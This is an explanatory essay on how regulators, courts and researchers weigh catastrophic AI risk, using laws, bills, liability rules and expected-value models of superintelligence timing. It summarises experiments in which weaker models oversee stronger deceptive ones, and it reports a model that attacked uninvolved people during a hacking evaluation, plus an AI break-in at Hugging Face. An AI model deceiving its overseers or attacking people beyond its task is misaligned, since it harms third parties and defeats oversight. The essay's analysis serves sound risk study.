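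New York's RAISE Act began with a stricter test. The version that the governor signed in December 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The law firm noted that later regulation or litigation would need to define "unreasonable risk", so regulators or judges would have decided its meaning instead of the company. The governor signed amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It now requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services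 will oversee it.

### The European Code of Practice

The European Union comes closer to requiring companies to make a decision about risk. The Safety and Security chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the chapter's fourth commitment, a company specifies "systemic risk acceptance criteria", determines whether the model's risks are acceptable, and decides "whether or not to proceed" on that basis (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*).

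For each kind of risk, the company normally defines tiers based on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company also has to allow a safety margin for the limits of its tests and safeguards. It should go ahead only if every systemic risk is acceptable. This combines capability thresholds with the kind of upper limit on risk described earlier.

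The company chooses the limit, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that companies cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release because they must set their criteria in advance. That is an improvement on a framework that leaves the decision to the company's judgement. The requirement does less to stop a company from moving a tier between models, as Anthropic did with its threshold for novel weapons in 2026. But under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a company that refuses.

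The Code also allows limited reasoning from precedent. A company can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed. For example, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, it need not publish the usual summaries of its framework and model report. To qualify, the new model must bring no materially different risk scenarios, score no higher on relevant quick tests, and have no known difference that could be expected to increase the risk.

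This exemption resembles the result model in law, under which a precedent settles a new case only if every difference between the two favors the precedent's outcome. Model B would not qualify based on Model A, because it helped novices more than Model A did. A slightly weaker and cheaper version of Model A probably would. The exemption therefore lets past cases settle easy decisions without letting a company argue that a more dangerous model is similar enough to the last one.

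### What Washington has agreed

The United States has no comparable federal law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state bills and foreign rules repeatedly include the same measures, such as safety frameworks, public disclosure and risk assessment, and suggests these could be a blueprint for Congress. President Trump has so far preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, he and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.

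*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor also checks the monitoring, and an independent board committee oversees all three. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

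In December the companies agreed that each will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold the first board reviews by then. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could meet every deadline and still release a model before its auditor had reached any conclusion. The auditors will also assess only whether the company's controls work, not whether the remaining risk is worth taking.

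Officials seem to have more influence over particular models than the Accord suggests. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. LawAI, a legal research institute, objects to the use of legally doubtful powers not designed for frontier AI, without due process for the company affected. Due process matters for case-based reasoning as well as for fairness, because if officials don't publish why they held one model back, the next company cannot show that its own model is different.

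### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who tests a model and how much discretion an official would have.

| Proposal | Who tests the model | What an official would decide |
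|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Whether to block a dangerous model, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Whether to approve each advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Whether a model meets federal standards, whether to block it anyway, and how fast capabilities may grow |

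The original FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, set duties that varied with the developer's size, including independent audits and risk-management frameworks (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, from November, adds a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). The revised version sets no binding safety standards, so companies would mostly weigh the risks themselves, as in California, until an official decided that a particular model was too dangerous.

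Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, an official would decide on each model separately. The official could do this without reasoning from earlier cases, by comparing each model with a fixed standard or estimating its costs and benefits afresh. But if the regulator approves several models a year, companies will soon cite earlier approvals, and an official who approved one model but refused another would need to explain how they differ.

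The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, is the closest of the three to a system of thresholds, because the government would set safety standards that models had to meet. The Commerce Secretary could also block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government's AI testing centre could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or what goes into building them. Such a limit would apply even if nobody had found anything wrong with a particular model. Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest bill, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months, by which time several generations of models might be on sale.

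An official with the power to block a model still has to decide what "dangerous" means. A model that shortens a drug trial by a year but slightly raises the chance of an attack might be blocked under a fixed limit on risk and allowed under a test that weighs risks against benefits. Unless Congress chooses between these tests, the first official to use the power will probably make that choice.

Amodei's position has moved toward stronger federal powers. In June he argued for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). His company's draft bill leaked in October, and Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. In November Amodei proposed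 legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators based inside companies, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and wider control of the pace of progress.

He also called for a defined administrative process. This would partly address LawAI's objection, since a company would know who was deciding and by what steps. But a process can't by itself determine how much risk the deciding official should accept, so two officials following the same steps could reach opposite verdicts on Model B.

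### How likely must a disaster be for a rule to pay?

If Congress creates an AI regulator, its staff will probably follow President Clinton's 1993 executive order, which allows US agencies to adopt a regulation only after a reasoned determination that its benefits justify its costs. Circular A-4, guidance from the White House budget office, explains how to compare the two. For the largest rules, it calls for a formal analysis of uncertainty using probabilities.

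When an agency cannot estimate a benefit, Circular A-4 recommends the break-even analysis that Sunstein described. The agency works out how large the benefit would have to be to justify the rule's cost. The Department of Homeland Security has used this method for rules against terrorism, because it can estimate what a rule costs but not how likely an attack is.

Suppose a rule requires three extra months of testing for every frontier model and costs companies $500 million a year. It is meant to prevent an attack that would kill 10,000 people. At $13 million a life, roughly the figure US agencies have used in recent years, the attack would cost $130 billion. The rule pays for itself if it reduces the yearly chance of the attack by more than:

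$500 million ÷ $130 billion = about 0.38%, or 1 in 260

If testing would stop half of all such attacks, the yearly chance of an attack without the rule would have to be at least 1 in 130. A complete analysis would also count what people lose by waiting. If delaying medical research by three months leads to 50 more deaths a year, that adds $650 million to the cost, and the rule must reduce the yearly chance of an attack by about 1 in 113.

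The answer depends heavily on which disaster the agency considers. For an attack that kills a million people, the first calculation gives a break-even point of 1 in 26,000, and almost any useful rule passes. Break-even analysis helps most when the required probability is clearly too high or too low to believe. Between 1 in 260 and 1 in 26,000, reasonable people could easily disagree about whether extra testing helps enough.

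The executive order applies to regulations but usually not to decisions about a single applicant. Under a licensing law like the MONITOR Act, the regulator might have to justify its general testing rules by their costs and benefits, but could then approve or reject each model without doing the same calculation.

### The barge and the formula

Courts can also judge whether a company took enough care, usually after somebody has been hurt. Under negligence law, people are liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Judges worked out what counts as reasonable care over many cases, one of which produced a test that resembles an expected value calculation.

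In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the court had to decide whether the owner of a barge, the *Anna C*, should bear part of the loss from its sinking. A tug's crew had interfered with the barge's mooring lines, and it broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank with a cargo of flour. But the barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and if he had been aboard he could have called for help before it sank.

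Judge Learned Hand first went through earlier decisions about absent attendants. Some had gone against the owner and some had not, and he concluded that they supplied no general rule. He then explained why. How much care an owner owes depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if it fails to take a precaution when:

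B < P × L

Hand did not put numbers into his formula. He noted that the harbour was crowded with wartime traffic and that January days are short, and held that it was fair to expect an attendant on board during daylight working hours. Two years later, in *Moisan v. Loftus*, he wrote that attempts to quantify these factors were "illusory", and useful at most for showing which factor mattered in a given dispute. Richard Posner, a scholar who later became a judge, made the formula central to the economic analysis of negligence in the 1970s. Judges more often tell juries to ask what a reasonable person would have done.

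Dividing both sides of the Hand formula by L gives a break-even probability of B ÷ L, and a precaution is required when P is greater than that. In practice, P should be the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of harm. Suppose better filters for Model B would cost $20 million a year and cut the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people by 1 in 10,000. At $13 million a life, the loss is $1.3 trillion and P × L is $130 million, so a company that did without the filters would be negligent. The same is true if the reduction is only 1 in 20,000, the difference that the testers could not detect in the earlier example. The company would stop being negligent only if the reduction were below about 1 in 65,000.

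A court can therefore sometimes reach a clear verdict from rough numbers. It also does not have to accept common industry practice as the standard. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tug owners responsible for not carrying working radios that could have warned them of a storm, even though most owners did not supply them. A court might similarly hold an AI company responsible for weak filters even if its competitors' filters were just as weak.

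### Losses that nobody can pay

A court can use the formula to decide what a company ought to have done, but it works as a deterrent only if the company expects to pay for the harm. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in the 1980s as the "judgment proof" problem, in which someone who can lose only what they own has too little reason to prevent a larger loss.

If Model B causes the $1.3 trillion attack, a developer worth $50 billion can lose at most $50 billion, so the filters save it an expected $5 million a year and cost it $20 million. A developer that cared only about money would leave them out, even if it knew that a court would later call this negligent. A larger developer could pay more, but not necessarily enough. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.3 trillion when it went public in November 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues, but much of that value would disappear after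 such an attack, leaving less to compensate the victims.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil sees another weakness in negligence. A court will usually ask whether the developer left out a specific precaution, such as a filter, and is less likely to ask whether the model should have been trained or released at all. He therefore favours strict liability for some AI harms, under which the developer pays even if it was careful. The developer then has a reason to compare B with P × L itself, and it probably knows more about P than a judge does.

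Amodei takes a different view, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), that companies should be responsible for harms "when they fail to exercise reasonable care", with responsibility divided according to fault. Mowshowitz, the blogger cited earlier as thezvi, agrees with Amodei that a federal law should not weaken existing liability and that liability alone cannot ensure safety. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Deliberate misuse of Model B by an attacker is a harder case, because the developer can argue that the attacker's crime was the real cause of the harm.

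Even under strict liability, a developer couldn't pay for a large enough disaster, so Weil proposes making developers pay earlier, through extra damages after smaller accidents. Suppose a model causes $10 million of damage in an incident that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a $1 trillion disaster. A court could add $1 billion, the expected loss from the disaster that did not happen. The court would need a reliable estimate of that chance, which Hand thought nobody ever had. The award would also face a constitutional obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages more than about nine times the ordinary damages will rarely be constitutional, and here they would be 100 times the ordinary damages.

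Liability can also discourage companies from doing the calculation. In experiments published in 2000, the economist Kip Viscusi asked mock jurors to consider a carmaker that had decided against a safety improvement. Jurors tended to punish the company more heavily if it had first compared the improvement's cost with the value of the lives at stake. An AI company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that a spreadsheet putting a price on 100,000 deaths would look terrible in court, and that it is safer to write "very low but not negligible".

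## What happens when AI's risks and benefits are put into one calculation?

Researchers outside the AI companies have less reason to fear a jury, and several have published calculations that a company's lawyers might discourage. Most of these calculations are about whether to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) and how long to wait before launching it, which is a larger decision than whether to release Model B.

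In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, the philosopher best known for warning that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom therefore tries to count the deaths that could result from never building it as well as those that could result from building it.

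### The 97% threshold

Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. In his simplest model, launching superintelligence either kills all of them at once or gives them much longer lives. Let x be the chance that it kills them, Y₀ the years an average person has left without it, and Y₁ the years they have left if it goes well. Launching raises life expectancy if:

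(1 − x) × Y₁ > Y₀, or equivalently x < 1 − Y₀ ÷ Y₁

Bostrom sets Y₀ at 40, because people live to about 73 on average and the median person is a little over 30. He sets Y₁ at 1,400, roughly the average lifespan if people kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. The threshold is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%, so launching would raise life expectancy even with a 95% chance of killing everyone.

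The table shows how the threshold changes with other assumptions.

| Assumptions | Launching beats never launching if the chance of death is below |
|---|---|
| 40 years without superintelligence, 1,400 with it | 97% |
| 40 years without, 100 with | 60% |
| 40 years without, 60 with | 33% |
| 40 years without, 60 with, each twice as good | 67% |
| 40 and 1,400 years, using Buchak's rule for a cautious person | 83% |
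| 40 and 1,400 years, plus 100,000 years of future lives per living person | 1.3% |

Being cautious makes surprisingly little difference. Even the cautious person in the earlier example of Buchak's rule would accept an 83% chance of death, because 1,400 years is so much more than 40. (Someone using maximin would never launch at all.)

Future people make an enormous difference. Suppose that for each person now alive, future people will enjoy 100,000 years of life as long as humanity survives. The figure is only an illustration. A catastrophe destroys those years, and not launching keeps them, so launching is better if:

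(1 − x) × (1,400 + 100,000) > 40 + 100,000, or x < 1.3%

This lower threshold is also sensitive to assumptions that nobody has a good way to estimate. If humanity had a 10% chance of dying out from other causes without superintelligence, the future without a launch would be worth only 90,000 years, and the threshold would rise to about 11%. If instead a successful launch made the future 10% larger, the threshold would rise to about 10%.

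Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, although he argued in 2003 that if you count everyone who might ever live, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

### The option to wait

The 97% threshold only compares launching now with never launching. Most people who want to slow AI down would prefer to launch later, when it is safer, and Bostrom's next model includes that option. Let p₀ be the chance of catastrophe if people launch today, and suppose safety research reduces it at a steady rate r. People die at a rate m₀ before the launch (1/40 a year) and m₁ after a successful one (1/1,400 a year). The best time to wait is:

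t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

If this comes out negative, the best choice is to launch immediately. Here are some results from the formula.

| Risk if launched today | Research cuts risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

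A long delay before launch makes sense only when the initial risk is high and safety research progresses at a moderate speed. People don't need to wait long if research is very fast, and if it hardly reduces the risk, waiting just means that more people die of old age before the launch. It is hard to see without the formula that slower research doesn't always justify a longer wait, which is a good reason to write one down.

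The 97% figure is much less alarming once waiting is an option. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the chance of catastrophe has fallen to about 19%. At that point, another year of research would reduce the risk by about two percentage points, a benefit roughly equal to the loss from another year of ordinary deaths. Assuming longer or better lives after the launch barely raises the 19% figure, because a better future is also a stronger reason to make sure of reaching it. So the simple model shows when launching is better than never launching, but not what risk is acceptable.

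A 19% chance of killing everyone is still shocking, and it comes from counting only people now alive. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) uses a very similar calculation to maximise the chance that humanity survives. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can.) The only downside of waiting is then the small chance each year that humanity dies out from something else, which is 0.1% in Binder's example. The risk from AI again falls by 10% a year, and the best time to launch is when it reaches about 1%. Starting from 50%, that takes nearly 40 years, compared with 9.4 in Bostrom's model. Both calculations use the same rate of safety progress, and almost all of the difference comes from whether deaths from old age count as losses that superintelligence could have prevented.

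Binder also points out that most people making such decisions care more about their own survival, or that of their descendants or ideals, than about humanity's. They will therefore accept more risk than is best for humanity. Even in Bostrom's model, people now alive can agree on every fact about the technology and still disagree about when to launch, because their interests depend on how long they have left to live. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, someone with five years left should want to launch at any risk below about 65%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it is about 13%.

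### Refinements

Bostrom adds several complications to the timing model. In the example with a 50% initial risk and 10% yearly progress, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to about 11 if people value each future year 3% less than the one before, because the centuries of extra life count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best wait falls to about seven years. Bostrom finds that greater risk aversion also lengthens the wait, but rarely by enough to change the overall results.

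A more important change to the calculation is to let the pace of safety research vary. Bostrom expects research to go fastest just after AGI exists but before wide deployment, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. He expects progress to slow once they have solved the easier problems. The best plan is then often to hurry toward AGI and pause for a few months or years before full deployment, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

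Bostrom assumed this burst of safety progress rather than measuring it. Anthropic's recent experience gives some reason to doubt it, because the company's most concrete tests stopped registering improvements as its models got better. If researchers learn little from having the real system, people have less reason to hurry to build it.

Bostrom's last model includes tests. When AGI arrives, nobody knows its risk of causing a catastrophe, which is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, so the average is 50%. Researchers test the system each time they have cut the risk by a fifth, and its probability of failing equals its current risk. By the first test, the average risk has fallen to 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%.

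The best plan is then a policy of launching early if the system keeps passing its tests and waiting if it keeps failing. This is a lot like the if-then rules in frontier safety frameworks, except that the calculation also determines when to stop waiting. Like the real tests for Model B, Bostrom's imaginary tests can identify a terrible system but usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. He adds that the tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

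### What critics say is missing

Many readers objected to counting only people now alive. One compared this to working out what a sociopath should do to achieve immortality, and said the conclusion follows almost entirely from the choice of whom to count. Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider this person-affecting view correct on its own. He thinks it could be one of several theories given some weight in a "moral parliament", and that working out what each one implies is normal in philosophy. He also argued that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. But someone can care less about future people than present people and still care a great deal about whether there are any future people. The table above suggests that giving future people even a hundredth of full weight, or 1,000 years each instead of 100,000, would lower the threshold from 97% to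 about 57%.

Even people who care only about the living may reject how Bostrom measures living people's interests. People want their children to be happy, and many would hate the end of the world for reasons unrelated to their own lifespans. Bostrom replied that concern for family can favour either waiting, because old people want their grandchildren to be safe, or speed, because young people want their grandparents to live. He conceded that a wish for the world to continue needs separate analysis.

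The surgery analogy also raises a problem about consent, because patients can refuse their own operations, but launching superintelligence would affect everyone, including people who don't want to live for 1,400 years. Buchak recommends extra caution when choosing for strangers. This caution changes little in Bostrom's simple model, but only because the model assumes that everyone wants a long life.

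The calculation also leaves out fates worse than death. Suppose a superintelligence has a 30% chance of leaving people in permanent servitude to whoever controls it, and that this is as bad as 1,400 years of healthy life is good. The highest acceptable chance of death then drops from 97% to about 37%. Few people would put the chance of servitude that high, but a critic could get the same result by assuming that servitude is less likely but worse.

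Other critics wanted Bostrom to consider safer ways to extend life, such as better medicine without superintelligence. He did, and found that they could greatly lengthen the best delay. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence. But he treats this as a variation and doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so his main results depend on a fairly bleak view of ordinary medicine.

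Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because real pauses can go wrong. They might push AI development toward less careful developers, or let computing power accumulate so that progress resumes with a dangerous jump. He looks most favourably on a leading developer using some of its lead to take extra precautions, because that kind of pause ends by itself when a rival catches up.

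### Growth against extinction

The benefits Bostrom counts are mostly extra years of life. In 2024 the economist Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk people should accept for economic growth. In his basic example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. People can run the AI for as long as they like, then switch it off and keep the gains.

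Jones assumes that a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year gains 10% of a year's consumption and risks 1% of a year of life, which is worth about 6% of a year's consumption, so it is worth the risk. As people get richer, though, they value life more relative to extra consumption. Once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the gain and the expected loss are equal and people should stop.

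How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. If doubling someone's consumption halves the value of another dollar, they should run it for 40 years. They would face a one in three chance of extinction and, if they survived, would be about 55 times richer. If doubling consumption cuts the value of another dollar to a quarter, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. Both assumptions are common in economics. Bostrom notes, in discussing Jones's work, that the acceptable risk also rises greatly if AI reduces death rates as well as raising incomes.

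For a company, this result is more troubling than a disagreement about the chance of disaster. The company could in principle estimate that chance better by learning more about the AI, but it can't use safety tests to find out how much people value their second million dollars.

### Where the probabilities might come from

Bostrom and Jones assume a level of risk and work out what follows from it. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues at MIT proposed that AI companies should have to calculate the risk of losing control of a superintelligence before building one. They called this risk the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, one of the physicists who considered whether the first atomic bomb test might set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere.

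Tegmark's group based its method on games in which a weaker AI model tried to supervise a stronger one that was trying to deceive it. They scored the models with Elo ratings, the chess rating system, and measured how the overseer's success changed as the gap in ratings grew. They then calculated how well a chain of AI systems would work, with each supervising a slightly stronger one. When the final system was 400 points stronger than the first overseer, the best chain succeeded about 52% of the time in a debating game, but only about 10% of the time in a game about hidden flaws in computer code. Tegmark estimated a more than 90% chance that a race to build such systems would end in loss of control.

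The experiments are useful because other groups can repeat them and test whether better oversight methods improve the scores. But to turn a game's score into a probability of losing control, someone has to decide which game most resembles real supervision, how large the gap will be, and whether one failure would be enough. Choosing the coding game instead of the debating game by itself raises the chance of failure from about 48% to 90%.

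In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records about the risk from biological weapons. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell back to 0.4% if there were also safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

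These numbers can be used in the calculations from earlier sections. The safeguards would reduce the yearly chance of an epidemic by about 1.1 percentage points and save at least 1,100 expected lives a year. At $13 million a life, they would be worth about $14 billion a year, far more than the cost of the three months of extra testing in the break-even example. A company considering Model B could start from these numbers instead of inventing its own, but it would still have to work out how much of the increase came from its own model.

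The same study gives a reason to be careful. Most of the experts expected that AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so in April 2025. The experts were badly wrong about AI, which was not their subject. They might have been better at judging how such an AI would change the risk of an epidemic, but this is hard to check, since even a 1.5% yearly risk would usually produce no epidemic for decades.

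### How much does six weeks buy?

Calculations can also correct mistaken impressions of how much a safety measure does. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Using a computer model of AI progress, the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, not the roughly six weeks one might assume. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. One reason for the small effect is that Anthropic's research continued during the delay.

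The group's model instead supports a waiting period before a company may use a new AI model to help develop the next one.

| Measure | Median delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Median delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day period as an experiment, and Amodei has suggested 60 to 90 days as a starting point for a law. The figures for 14 days assume the rule stays in force while AI rapidly improves itself. For the longer period, the group assumed the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model, which it calls generous. The group also says the estimates are very uncertain, but even if they are wrong by a factor of three, the six-week delay looks much less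 important than its length suggests. Someone relying on judgement alone would probably have ranked it above a two-week wait.

The estimate can also be used to work out how much the delay must reduce the risk. Suppose, as Bostrom does, that a successful superintelligence would save the 170,000 people who die each day. Delaying it by three days would then mean about 510,000 more deaths, or one person in 16,000. The delay would be worthwhile if the extra safety work reduced the chance of killing everyone by more than 1 in 16,000. Many people who disagree about AI would accept that six weeks of serious work could do that, so even someone impatient for superintelligence has little reason to object.

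### Unequal stakes on both sides

In November 2026, two writers on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers post, disagreed about whether it is far worse to be too cautious about AI or not cautious enough. Katja Grace (2026) wrote in *Live disagreements with people around me* that the stakes of regulating AI too much are "minuscule" compared with those of regulating it too little. She argued that people could start again if stopping turned out to be a mistake, and she thinks the risk of staying stopped for an extremely long time is low. She compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who won't let you put out the flames in case they can never get warm again.

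By contrast, wolajacy (2026) argued in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. In wolajacy's view, recent progress depends on heavy investment that will be hard to restart once it stops. A pause would therefore probably bring an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and progress during which AI would advance only as computer chips gradually improved.

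Neither Grace nor wolajacy gives a probability that a pause would become permanent, but whether pausing is better can depend on that probability. Bostrom's figures are 40 more years of life if AI is never launched and 1,400 if it is launched safely. If launching now has a 20% chance of killing everyone and launching after a pause has a 5% chance, launching now gives an average of 1,120 years. Pausing gives an average of 1,330 years if people restart and 40 if they never do, ignoring deaths during the pause. Pausing is therefore better if the chance of never restarting is below about 16%. Grace would presumably put the chance well below that, and wolajacy above it.

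Even a temporary slump could support wolajacy's side. Under Bostrom's constant death rate, only about 37% of the people now alive would survive a 40-year slump. But adding 100,000 years of future life for each living person supports Grace's side, because even a permanent pause would then be better than launching now, provided humanity could survive without superintelligence.

The two writers could therefore agree that the stakes are unequal and still need to settle whom to count and how likely a pause is to last. The best evidence on how long a pause would last is probably the history of technologies that governments or investors abandoned, including how many came back. To use that history, the writers would have to decide which of those technologies AI most resembles.

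## Which method copes better with capabilities no one has seen before?

People arguing about a pause can compare AI with several abandoned technologies. But when a company's new model can do something no earlier model could, the company may have no similar case in its records and no column in its decision table for the harm the model might do.

### The catastrophe missing from the record

Suppose a company has released 30 models with filters, and none has led to a catastrophe. If each has a similarity of 0.3 to the next model and a value of +6, release scores 54 under Gilboa and Schmeidler's formula, while restriction scored 2.4 in the earlier table. A catastrophe that has never happened adds nothing to either score, however bad it would be, so a clean record always favours release.

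The company could add an imagined case in which a release leads to a mass-casualty attack, with a value of −10,000. Restriction then scores higher than release if the new model's similarity to the model in that case is above about 0.005. Nobody can judge similarity that finely, and anyone who tries is really guessing how likely the attack is.

Statisticians have a quick way to work out how much a clean record proves. If each release has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe, and the releases are independent, the chance of 30 clean releases in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. This falls to 5% when:

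p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = about 9.5%

So the record makes a catastrophe rate above roughly 10% hard to believe, but says little against 5% or 2%. For n clean trials the limit is close to 3 ÷ n, which doctors know as the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it in a 1983 article titled *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

| Releases without a catastrophe | Highest rate the record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence |
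|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A company releasing a model every month would need 2,500 years to show from its record alone that the chance is below 1 in 10,000. It may have other good reasons to believe the chance is that low, such as the rarity of attackers with any biological training, but then those reasons support the figure, and the 30 clean releases add very little.

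The calculation also assumes that the next model is like the last 30. If model 31 can do something that none of them could, we can't use their record to put an upper limit on its risk.

Anyone alive to read the historical record will find no catastrophe that killed everyone, because no one would have survived it. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this gap in the evidence an "anthropic shadow" (the term is unrelated to the company Anthropic).

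A company can learn more from near misses, which are much more common than disasters. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied serious faults at reactors and estimated how likely each was to lead to core damage. Somebody could try this with OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. But nobody understands how a break-in by an AI model could develop into a catastrophe as well as nuclear engineers understand how a fault develops into a meltdown.

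### The outcome missing from the table

Calculation can fail earlier, when people list the outcomes. Releasing Model B had an expected value of 89.9 points at a 0.1% chance of danger. If B could also do harm in a way nobody had thought of, the result would still be 89.9, because leaving an outcome out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Maximin and minimax regret also use only the listed outcomes, and robust decision making varies the numbers hundreds of times without adding any outcomes to the list.

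The company could add a column called "something else", but the company would then need to give that column a probability and a value. Test results could hardly change the probability, since nobody knows what results "something else" would produce.

People can easily leave out an outcome that seems obvious afterwards. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Someone deciding whether to test Model B for another three months would probably have counted the delay as a drawback and assumed the testing itself was harmless.

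*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that capabilities no one has seen before are the central problem in estimating catastrophic risk from AI. It contrasts this with drug regulation, where doctors already know what liver damage is and how to treat it, so a regulator mainly has to find out how often a new drug causes it. With frontier AI, analysts cannot complete the list of catastrophes to which they would assign probabilities. People also tend to assume that nothing can be worse than what has already happened, which the paper, following the writer Nassim Taleb, calls the Lucretius problem.

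Their remedy comes from terrorism insurance. The US Treasury sends insurers a detailed scenario for a hypothetical attack and asks how much they would lose. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with a light wind from the southwest.

Carpenter and colleagues propose doing this regularly for AI. One group writes a specific story about a catastrophe, preferably including a step at which someone could have prevented it. A second group, with experience in underwriting, estimates how likely the story is and how much damage it would do. An agency combines these figures with estimates for past events, publishes the result and commissions another story. Because the underwriters did not write the story, they can more easily dismiss it as far-fetched, so the process can reassure people as well as alarm them.

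The paper gives a formula for the expected loss that an analyst misses by not speculating:

loss missed = (1 − π) × λ × ξ

Here λ is how often the imagined catastrophe would happen, ξ is the average loss when it does, and π is the chance that the analyst would have thought of it anyway. A catastrophe that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 10,000 people accounts for ten expected deaths a year. An analyst with a 30% chance of thinking of it would miss seven of those ten on average.

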